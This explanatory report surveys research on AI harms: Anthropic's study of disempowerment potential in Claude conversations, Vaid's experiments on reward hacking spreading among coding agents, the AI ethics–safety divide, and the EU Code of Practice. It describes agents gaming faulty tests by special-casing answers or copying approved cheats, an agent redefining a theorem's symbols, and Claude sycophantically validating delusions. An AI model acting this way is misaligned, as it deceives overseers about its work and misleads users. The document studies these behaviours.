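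The council also worried that minors would gain access to erotic chats. OpenAI estimates users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and at one point the system mistook about 12 percent of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access. OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system met industry standards and that no such system would be perfect. The error rate was a strong reason to delay the launch, but it does not explain why OpenAI asked for research on attachment, which would remain a risk even if the age checks worked perfectly.

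The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that investors may have made the decisive objection. Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". The company was also facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

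Business priorities probably explain the timing best. OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, the same week, and The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* describes a wider shift toward productivity tools. A company that is cutting side projects has little reason to keep one that its advisers, some employees and some investors dislike. The council may have helped make adult mode easy to cut, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI would have dropped a profitable project on the council's advice.

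The pause was still in place in September 2026, when the latest available report, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), said that the project had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. OpenAI has never said what result from its long-term research would allow the launch, or who would judge it.

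## Harms visible only in large numbers: real conversations and groups of agents

OpenAI learned that its 2025 update was too flattering largely because users complained. Other hazards might draw few complaints, because cases are rare or because the people affected like the model's responses. Others arise only when many copies of a model work together. Two studies from 2026 looked for such hazards. Anthropic searched 1.5 million real conversations for signs that Claude was weakening people's judgment. A researcher at Harvard Business School tested whether AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision, learn from one another to cheat.

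### What Anthropic meant by disempowerment

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values. For example, someone may be deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI could convince them that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure them into putting economic needs first when they care more about nature. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their view, which they send anyway.

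A transcript rarely shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the potential for a conversation to have one of these effects. In safety engineering terms, they counted hazards rather than harms. They rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Kind of potential | A severe case | Severe cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | About 1 in 1,300 conversations |
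| Value judgment distortion | A user trusts only Claude's moral guidance | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | A user hands over decisions in many areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability.

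### Searching conversations that nobody reads

The researchers randomly sampled consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those with little relevance, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims, leaving 110,233 conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each one and wrote short descriptions of what had happened. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarized each group. The researchers saw only the counts and summaries.

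Anthropic contrasts this tool, then called Clio, with evaluations and red teaming, which require testers to know in advance what they are looking for. In this study, the researchers partly knew what they were looking for. They developed their categories with the help of patterns that a model had found in conversations, but they had told the model to look for signs of power and dependence. Two of the four researchers had already helped write a theory of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as AI takes over their roles in the economy and culture.

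A large sample is still an advantage because severe reality distortion is rare. Someone who read 1,000 ordinary conversations would have almost an even chance of seeing no cases, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000. The risk also varied by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1 percent of those about software.

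These rates depend on how well the models classified the conversations. When checked against human labels for 50 conversations, Opus chose the same level 74 percent of the time and was within one level 96 percent of the time. A classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except a severe case, so the second figure is weak evidence of accuracy. The sample is also too small to show much about accuracy on severe cases, which are so rare that a few false alarms could inflate the rate. On the other hand, the first filter discarded about 12 percent of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on some measure.

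The summaries are less reliable than the counts. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the tool tends to produce the worst interpretation of a conversation and may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". It advises researchers not to use the summaries to estimate how common a harm is. Sharma and colleagues took their main rates from the classifiers, as the appendix recommends, but used the summaries to conclude that sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude distorted reality. The summaries also revealed that a classifier had flagged some users for treating Claude as their master when they were making Claude call *them* "Master".

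### Users liked many of these conversations

To learn what users thought, the researchers analyzed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average, so here too the ratings hid a hazard.

Anthropic reports that this pattern reversed when users seemed to have acted on Claude's output or adopted its values. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude wrote, and regretted it. But the method partly produces this reversal, because the classifier used expressions of regret as one sign of these cases. The result for value judgments is especially doubtful, since the researchers could not find any true examples to test that classifier on.

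People who had come to believe something false kept giving high ratings, even when they had apparently ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. Most showed no regret, so a company that waited for complaints would receive few from them.

Moderate and severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but the researchers could not say whether the models caused it. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started giving ratings.

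### What one conversation cannot show

The study measured how often severe reality distortion occurs per conversation, which does not determine how many people are affected. Suppose everyone has five conversations a week, or 260 a year. At the published rate of 1 in 1,300 conversations, severe reality distortion would occur an average of 0.2 times per person per year. If the cases were spread at random, about 18 percent of users would have at least one that year. If each affected user had 20, only 1 percent of users would be affected, but far more seriously.

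Researchers would have to follow users over time to tell whether a person who asks Claude what to text a girlfriend becomes less able to write to her alone. They cannot see most of what happens after a chat ends. They found signs of false beliefs taking hold in 0.048 percent of conversations and of regretted or misaligned actions in 0.018 percent, but they consider these figures lower limits because many people never report back to the chatbot. They also had no comparison group, so they cannot tell whether Claude caused a delusion or only went along with one.

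Other methods could answer some of these questions. Sharma and colleagues call for interviews, studies across many sessions and randomized trials. They cite two trials of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to well-being.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a computer science doctoral student at Stanford, as saying that no independent source can corroborate the companies' usage reports. Reuel helps lead the AI Observatory, a public collection of 24,521 conversations that users agreed to share. At Claude's rate, a collection that small would contain only about 19 severe reality distortions.

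In a pilot that Anthropic (2026) described in August, groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each used their own questions to analyze about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic chose the groups partly for expertise it lacked. The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved people delegating consequential work, defined as work that affects others or is hard to undo. Severe action distortion, at 1 in 6,000, sounds similar but is a much narrower concept, so the results depend heavily on who writes the question. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions, an error that is hard to catch when nobody can read the chats.

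Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and that studying each user's conversations together could help it recognize sustained patterns. It does not report that the study changed a model or delayed a release.

### A peer-pressure experiment with AI agents

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, people working for the experimenter all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. The real participants gave that answer too a little more than a third of the time. Later research found that people also break rules more readily after seeing others break them.

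*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) adapted this kind of experiment to AI agents that write code. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. For example, if a test wrongly required 2 + 2 to equal 5, an agent could cheat by writing a calculator with a special rule for 2 + 2. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish honestly.

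In a first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code that labeled each entry accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat there, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

That comparison cannot show which feature of the record made the difference, so Vaid planted entries, much as Asch had planted confederates in his groups, and changed one feature at a time. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the 17 experiments.

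| Change | Cheated without it | Cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat in the record | 44% | 96% |
| A line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| An honest teammate's warning in the team chat, when the cheat had no label | 64% | 21% |

The timing of a warning mattered. Once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 percent of agents cheated despite the warning. Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw one still cheated.

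The habit could also carry over to new problems. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for agents that had not seen one. The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid cites another study in which an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so one company's models can't all be assumed to be immune.

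### Cheating in networks of 256

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over four rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12 percent when they posted warnings.

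Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This gap is weaker evidence of contagion than the experiments with planted records, because Vaid did not randomly assign most agents' neighbors to cheat. Neighbors may both cheat because they face the same tempting problem. Research on whether friends pick up habits from each other has the same difficulty. The choice of problem certainly mattered, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

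Vaid reached the total of 20,111 "agents" by counting an agent again in each round, so the 9,167 in the network experiment were about 2,300 agents over four rounds. Of the total, 16,129 were sessions of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. These sessions provide a lot of evidence about how that model behaves in different situations, but they are nothing like a sample of 16,129 different people.

Some evidence comes from less controlled settings. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, an agent in a group working on mathematical proofs changed what a theorem's symbols meant, which made an unproven claim trivially true. Other agents found the trick in a shared library where the system saved accepted proofs. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* is more cautious about how much agents influenced each other in another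 incident, since they probably found the message board where exploits were circulating only because they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Objections to treating agents like human subjects

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that experiments on people assume a subject with a body, beliefs and a self that continues through time. A model session has no reputation to protect and no colleagues to face the next day. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) objects more specifically to using agents as substitutes for human participants. Vaid's experiments did not do this. They used ideas from research on people to predict what software will do.

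Researchers can still read too much into the behavior. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares some research on AI scheming to the attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on anecdotes and credited the animals with human traits. Vaid's controlled comparisons avoid the reliance on anecdotes, but using terms such as "group norm" and "permission" risks crediting the agents with human traits.

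An agent might also copy a cheat just because the text is in its context. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) gave six small open models a wrong answer that was repeated and attributed to no one. The models abandoned 66.5 percent of their correct answers, compared with 10.3 percent when the researchers only asked them to check again. Attributing the wrong answer to a panel of experts raised the figure to 79.4 percent, so most of the apparent conformity did not depend on the answer coming from a group.

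Some of Vaid's results support this objection. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no named author raised cheating from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60, and saying that it came from an accepted teammate made no further difference. In a later experiment, all 84 agents copied a teammate's cheat, but 72 of 84 also copied it when it appeared as their own earlier work. The evidence for the effect of approval is much stronger than for the effect of teammates. A single sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted was enough to make 30 of 68 lone agents cheat.

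Models' training data also includes descriptions of the classic experiments. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), one of OpenAI's open models followed the group in an Asch-style task 83 percent of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it didn't. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed either way. Recognition is less of a problem for Vaid, whose agents worked on an ordinary coding task, though a model might still recognize a published benchmark.

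The spread of cheating is a hazard for a company that runs teams of agents, whether or not anything like peer pressure causes it, but the remedy depends on the cause. If agents copy cheats because those cheats were approved, better checks before the system accepts work should help. If agents mainly need to see how the trick works, the company should remove rejected cheats from the record, a remedy Vaid has not yet tested.

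### What came from social science and what from engineering

Vaid's CV (2024) lists a Stanford doctorate in communication with a focus on media psychology. Vaid's earlier work was on the psychological effects of digital technology, including a project described in the Stanford King Center's *Digital Media and Wellbeing in India*. Vaid is the paper's only author and has a stake in a start-up that simulates companies with AI agents.

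The prediction that approval would spread cheating came from social science, as did the method of changing one cue at a time. The faulty tests came from an existing engineering benchmark. Vaid also needed software to run thousands of sessions and detect cheating, plus other models to check the results without information about which condition an agent had been in. A media psychologist could do all of this alone, which is some evidence against a sharp divide between people who understand groups and people who can test models. An engineer could have run the same experiments, but testing each agent by itself would not have revealed the effect.

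The disempowerment study depended more on engineering, since no team of interviewers could classify 1.5 million private conversations. Its account of values draws on the psychologists Shalom Schwartz and Carl Rogers. But the line between moderate and severe came from a researcher's answers to Claude's questions about example cases. The paper does not mention clinicians helping to draw that line, which is a weakness in a study that counts confirmed delusions. It does recommend working with clinicians on future tests for users in crisis.

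### Effects on work and institutions

Both studies miss much of what evaluators call systemic impact. Suppose law firms stop hiring junior lawyers because senior ones can do the same work with AI. If every conversation were accurate and every senior lawyer acted on their own values, Anthropic's classifier would flag nothing, yet graduates would have lost the jobs through which they enter the profession. Sharma and colleagues leave such structural changes to future research, along with harm that users do to other people through AI.

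Institutions can also change when many people use AI in ways that are individually harmless. If AI helps ten times as many people write a reasonable complaint to a housing court, the court may become too slow to help any of them. Many agents interact in Vaid's networks, but the networks contain no judges, customers or employees, and every task is a programming problem. They cannot show whether people in a company would notice the cheating or whom it would harm.

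Anthropic has studied some of AI's effects on work among its own staff, and the study raised questions about how people will keep their technical expertise, learn from mentors and collaborate as they rely more on Claude. Interviews could reveal, for example, that junior engineers have stopped asking senior ones for help, which no chat log would record. But employees of an AI developer are unusual workers. To learn whether a whole profession is losing its skills, researchers would have to compare many workplaces over several years, including some that hardly use AI and so barely appear in any developer's data.

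## The divide between AI ethics and AI safety research

Research on whether AI agents copy each other's cheating usually counts as AI safety, while research on how AI affects workers usually counts as AI ethics. Both fields try to prevent harm from AI, but they developed separately, and some members of each accuse the other of wasting effort. The split affects the search for hazards because some hazards, such as emotional dependence on a flattering chatbot, belong to both fields.

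AI ethics and AI safety both draw researchers from several disciplines. Many AI ethics researchers are computer scientists who work on the mathematics of fairness, while psychologists and political scientists have run some of the safety experiments on persuasion. The divide between the two fields therefore only partly matches the one between engineers and social scientists.

### The two fields in their own terms

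Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who argued that superhuman AI could turn out so well or so badly that people must work on its safety in advance. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restated this concern as engineering problems, including reward hacking and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. Safety researchers also study misuse, such as people using AI for help with weapons, and ways to keep control of a model that tries to deceive its developers.

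AI ethics began with systems already in use, such as facial recognition and hiring software. Its researchers ask whether a system's errors fall more heavily on some groups, who is accountable for them, and how a person can challenge a decision. Many doubt that a technical fix is enough and want the people affected to have a say in the design.

Safety and ethics researchers can see the same failure differently. One American health-care model, for example, underrated Black patients' needs. A safety researcher would say its developers gave it the wrong objective. An ethics researcher would add that a better objective would not end the unequal spending on Black patients.

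*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers. Facial recognition and the lack of any way to appeal an automated decision came up almost only in ethics papers, while backdoor attacks and collusion between AI agents came up almost only in safety papers. Both fields studied how to explain a model's decisions, how to learn what people value, and how to govern AI.

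### Whether distant risks distract from present ones

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the dangers of language models, whose authors objected. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of them, Margaret Mitchell: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the AI ethics institute DAIR, called the harms "real and present" and attributed them to the people and companies that deploy AI. *Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk, the risk of human extinction, as fearmongering.

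*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this distraction argument step by step. Critics say that talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion toward the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that does not exist yet. They conclude that it distracts from harms happening now.

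Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly every step. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and that it also made more people worry about extinction. In 2024 California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what we would expect if the argument were right. They also deny that attention is fixed, though they accept there may be some tradeoffs. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, so they are not neutral, but their examples are easy to check. The examples can't show how much more politicians would have done about current harms if nobody had mentioned extinction.

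Two political scientists, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested the argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In one experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction, and a larger experiment found no such drop.

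This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Citizens can worry about two things at once, but foundations have to choose what to fund and companies have to choose whom to hire. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence". That is only one person's impression, but the distraction argument is most plausible for this kind of competition, which the experiments did not test.

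The best reply is that work on present harms and work on future ones can support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from today's AI may make other catastrophes more likely or worse. For example, widespread misinformation might weaken a country's response to a pandemic. In an essay that Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024) recommends, Heidy Khlaaf argues that a society unable to prevent today's harms is poorly prepared to control larger ones. This reply works better for manipulation, where the same experiments can inform both concerns, than for bioweapons. A filter that blocks instructions for making a virus doesn't help someone whose loan application an algorithm wrongly rejected.

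### Whether ethics tells an engineer what to build

The other argument, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is a complaint about usefulness. An engineer told that a model should be "just" or "inclusive" may not know what to change in the code.

Many of the arguments against AI ethics appear in *The uselessness of AI ethics* (Munn, 2022). Munn notes that one list of AI principles had grown to more than 80 entries, and that a term like "sustainability" can mean whatever a company needs it to mean. In one study he cites, telling software developers to consider their profession's code of ethics made no discernible difference to their decisions. In another, people at five companies that developed AI all agreed that ethics was important, but all said their development work did not take it into account.

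Munn criticizes lists of principles, and calls the fashion for them a "dangerous distraction" from work on oppression, accuracy and auditing. He is not defending safety research, and includes "safety" among the terms whose meaning people dispute. Lists of principles are only a small part of AI ethics. The field has also produced tests for bias and standard documents that describe a model or dataset and its limits, all of which engineers can use.

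Vagueness sometimes reflects a choice that somebody has to make. Suppose a bank uses a model to flag loan applicants who are likely to default. In one group of 100 applicants, 50 would default, and in another group of 100, 20 would. In each group, the model flags 80 percent of the people who would default, and 80 percent of the people it flags would default.

The model wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable applicants in the first group and 4 of the 80 in the second, so a reliable applicant from the first group is four times as likely to be flagged, even though the model sounds fair by another measure. As long as the default rates differ and the model makes mistakes, no adjustment can make all three measures equal across the two groups. We can't decide which one matters most just by asking which is fair, but a rule can require the bank to choose one, give its reasons and publish the results,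 and an engineer can build a model to meet that rule.

Ethics teams can also give specific advice that is easy to implement. In 2022 Microsoft's ethics and society team warned that Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text, could copy living artists' styles and threaten their livelihoods. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, the team suggested blocking prompts that contained living artists' names. Employees said the company launched the tool in test countries without doing so, but Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address the team's concerns.

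### How rarely the two fields work together

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the divide. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. This left 6,442 papers, of which 9.5 percent contained keywords from both lists. They labeled each author by the keywords in all of that author's papers and mapped co-authorships, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

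The main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of collaborations between people in the same field, which was 83.1 percent. If the fields were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random, it would be about 50 percent. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers.

Both percentages are lower than the overall figure because a collaboration between the fields counts once in the total but against each field separately. If there were 100 collaborations within safety, 77 within ethics and 36 between them, then 177 of the 213, or 83.1 percent, would be within a field. Collaborations within safety would be 100 of the 136 that involve a safety researcher, and those within ethics would be 77 of the 113 that involve an ethics researcher. These proportions almost exactly match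 the published percentages.

This calculation allows for only two groups, yet Roytburg and Miller class 51 percent of the authors in this network as mixed. They seem to have either left the mixed authors out or assigned each one to a side, but they do not say which. If they left them out, the headline figure describes less than half of the authors. If they assigned them, many of the collaborations counted as within one field involve people who work in both.

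The keywords can make the divide look smaller or larger than it is. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so a fairness researcher who once mentioned testing could count as mixed, and the 51 percent may overstate how many people cross over. But co-authors share papers and therefore keywords, which makes them look alike. If two people have each written two papers, one of them together, half the evidence for each person's label comes from the same paper. A better test would label each person by the papers they wrote without the other.

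Roytburg and Miller checked whether chance could explain their results by comparing the real network with two artificial ones, called null models. One keeps every collaboration but shuffles the labels "safety" and "ethics" among the authors. The other keeps each author's number of collaborators but changes who they are. Homophily was higher in the real network than in either null model. But shuffling the labels cannot correct for the shared papers, because it breaks the connection between papers and labels.

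The null models cast more doubt on the study's other main claim, that the connection between the fields depends on a few people. According to the abstract, 5 percent of papers account for more than 85 percent of the links between the fields, but in the detailed results that figure is for authors. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The table shows how this share changes as the researchers remove the best-connected authors from the network.

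| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Changed collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The share is almost as high with random labels, so a small number of busy authors would connect any two groups of these researchers. Roytburg and Miller write that the links collapse much faster in the real network than in the null models, but by this measure they collapse only slightly faster than with shuffled labels, though much faster than with changed collaborators. The more modest claim that the best-connected authors did more than their share of the work across fields is better supported. Homophily rose from 83.1 to 90.7 percent when the researchers removed the top 400, which suggests that this claim is right.

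The gap between the fields is also smaller than the headline figure suggests. Of all pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9 percent are connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 percent when field labels are assigned at random. The share is 15.0 percent for pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure they are slightly farther from one another than from safety researchers.

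The study also covers only conferences, mostly in machine learning and language processing. It would leave out a psychologist who publishes in psychology journals, even if she worked with safety researchers every day. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh avoid part of this problem by including preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers, and by looking at what papers discuss instead of who wrote them. An AI model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined ideas from both. It classified 95.4 percent of the papers as disengaged and found that only 59 made a serious attempt to connect the two fields.

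"Disengaged" is a harsh word for some of these papers, because someone writing about a narrow mathematical problem has no particular reason to discuss the other field. The scores are also uncertain, because the two researchers at first agreed only moderately with the model, and agreement improved after they read its reasons. Still, 75 percent of ethics papers and 60 percent of safety papers never referred to the other field. The two studies use different methods and have different weaknesses, so the divide is probably real, although neither study measures its size well.

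### What happened to company ethics teams

Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022, Microsoft cut the team to about seven, mostly by transferring people within the company. It eliminated the team on March 6, 2023, during layoffs of 10,000 employees. Platformer obtained a recording of an October 2022 meeting in which John Montgomery, a vice president, described very high pressure from the company's leaders to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. He told the team that it was "evolving" and that more of the work would move into product groups.

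Microsoft replied that over six years it had increased the number of people responsible for putting its AI principles into practice, both in product groups and in its Office of Responsible AI. That may be true, but the office writes the rules, while the team had shown designers how to apply them. A former employee said people would read the principles and not know how they applied.

In the best-known dispute at Google, the company fired AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru in 2020 after she had published a paper critical of large language models, according to Platformer. Google said she had resigned. Several other leaders of its ethics work then left.

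Two companies cannot establish a trend, and the Microsoft case does not fit the distraction argument well. The team lost out to a product launch, and nothing in Platformer's account suggests that research on human extinction replaced it. Lazar and Nelson mentioned reports that companies were cutting such teams while spending heavily on technical safety, but outsiders cannot easily check whether the cuts funded that spending. Safety teams are not secure either. OpenAI reportedly disbanded the team behind its Preparedness Framework in July 2026, though the company denies it.

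The separation also exists in company rules. Google's and OpenAI's safety frameworks cover only a few severe risks, and OpenAI's no longer covers persuasion. A finding about discrimination or dependence may therefore reach the right experts at these companies without entering the process that can delay a release.

Some organizations do both kinds of work. At Google DeepMind, Laura Weidinger worked on the framework for evaluating social and ethical risks and on the manipulation experiments. Anthropic has housed its Societal Impacts team and its red team in one institute since March 2026. Sharing an organization makes it easier for teams to compare their lists of hazards, though they may still keep separate lists.

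Researchers outside companies are also trying to bring the two fields together. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has both fields in its name and runs an annual conference. But one participant told Bo and colleagues that its attempts to unite the fields "didn't quite work this year". Roytburg and Miller note that its call for papers tends to put the two fields' topics in separate tracks. In Bo and colleagues' survey, technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than any other group.

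### A hazard that belongs to both

A single hazard can be split between safety and ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list sycophancy as a safety risk and emotional over-reliance as an ethics risk. Roytburg and Miller's keywords split manipulation in a similar way, with "strategic manipulation" under safety and "human autonomy" under ethics.

A lonely user may depend on a chatbot because it always agrees. A safety researcher is likely to measure how often the model agrees with false statements and train it to do so less. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask who becomes dependent, whether they had anyone else to talk to, and whether the company profits from their dependence. Either could solve only part of the problem. Users may trust a model more when it disagrees politely and so come to depend on it more, while a reminder to take a break does not make the model flatter them less.

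Ethics and safety researchers give even less joint attention to hazards that involve many AI systems. Of the 163 papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not class as disengaged, only six dealt with failures such as collusion or poor coordination among AI systems. Safety researchers may work out how cheating spreads among a company's agents without asking which customers or employees it would harm.

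The academic divide probably wasn't to blame for OpenAI's release of a flattering update in April 2025, since the company already had people working on both sycophancy and emotional reliance and gave neither group the authority to block the release. But the divide does make researchers less likely to run a useful experiment that varies how much a chatbot flatters people and then follows them for months to see who comes to depend on it.

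## The EU Code of Practice and the expertise it asks for

In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which covers both typical concerns of AI ethics, such as discrimination, and typical concerns of AI safety, such as weapons. Companies that sign the Code agree to test their most advanced models for harmful manipulation and to use testers who know the subject, but they do not agree to use people with such knowledge to draw up the list of hazards.

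### Whom the Code covers

The Code explains how a company can comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can designate other models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counts GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models with systemic risk.

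The Act has little detail on how to assess a systemic risk, so the Commission appointed independent experts to work this out. Nine of them led the work on safety and security, published as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. One of the nine was Anka Reuel, who later studied how little developers report about their models' social impacts. The group expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

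Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies whether they sign or not. Samwald and colleagues add that following the Code does not conclusively prove compliance with the Act. The signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### From five types of risk to a list

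Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text, sets out how a signatory identifies risks:

1. The company lists risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must draw on the Code's examples, which include risks to mental health, privacy, non-discrimination and democratic processes.
2. While making the list, it takes into account general research, past incidents and near misses, what it has learned from monitoring released models, and information from the Commission's AI Office.
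3. It analyzes each risk, including where the risk comes from, how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it.
4. It decides which of these risks are systemic and stem from the model.
5. It adds four risks regardless of what it decided: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
6. It writes scenarios for every risk still on the list.

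Emotional dependence on a chatbot could be a risk to public mental health, so a careful company would consider it at the start. But the company could drop this risk at the fourth step. The Code treats it as essential that a systemic risk be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. People fell in love with Replika's much weaker chatbots in 2020, so a company could argue that dependence doesn't meet this condition. The company would have to describe its identification process to the AI Office, but the Code doesn't prescribe a conclusion.

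The Code also does not say who should make the list. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) encouraged companies to include outside experts, academics and civil society in identifying risks, and to try to hear a diverse range of views. The final text mentions expert panels, interviews with laypeople and community consultations, but only as possible ways to gather information. A company could rely on web searches and a literature review instead. Fieldwork like Kahn's in Togo would fit the Code well, but the Code does not require it.

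The second draft also set a target for large companies to spend 10 percent of their research hours on exploratory safety research. The drafters later removed all such numerical targets. Signatories must still do some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behavior, but the Code makes this part of evaluating risks already on the list.

### What counts as harmful manipulation

The Code defines harmful manipulation as the risk of "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting. The targets are either large numbers of people or a few whose decisions matter a great deal. The definition emphasizes long exchanges and influence that people cannot reasonably detect, and it mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

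The UK AI Security Institute's experiments support the concern about long exchanges better than the concern about personalized targeting.

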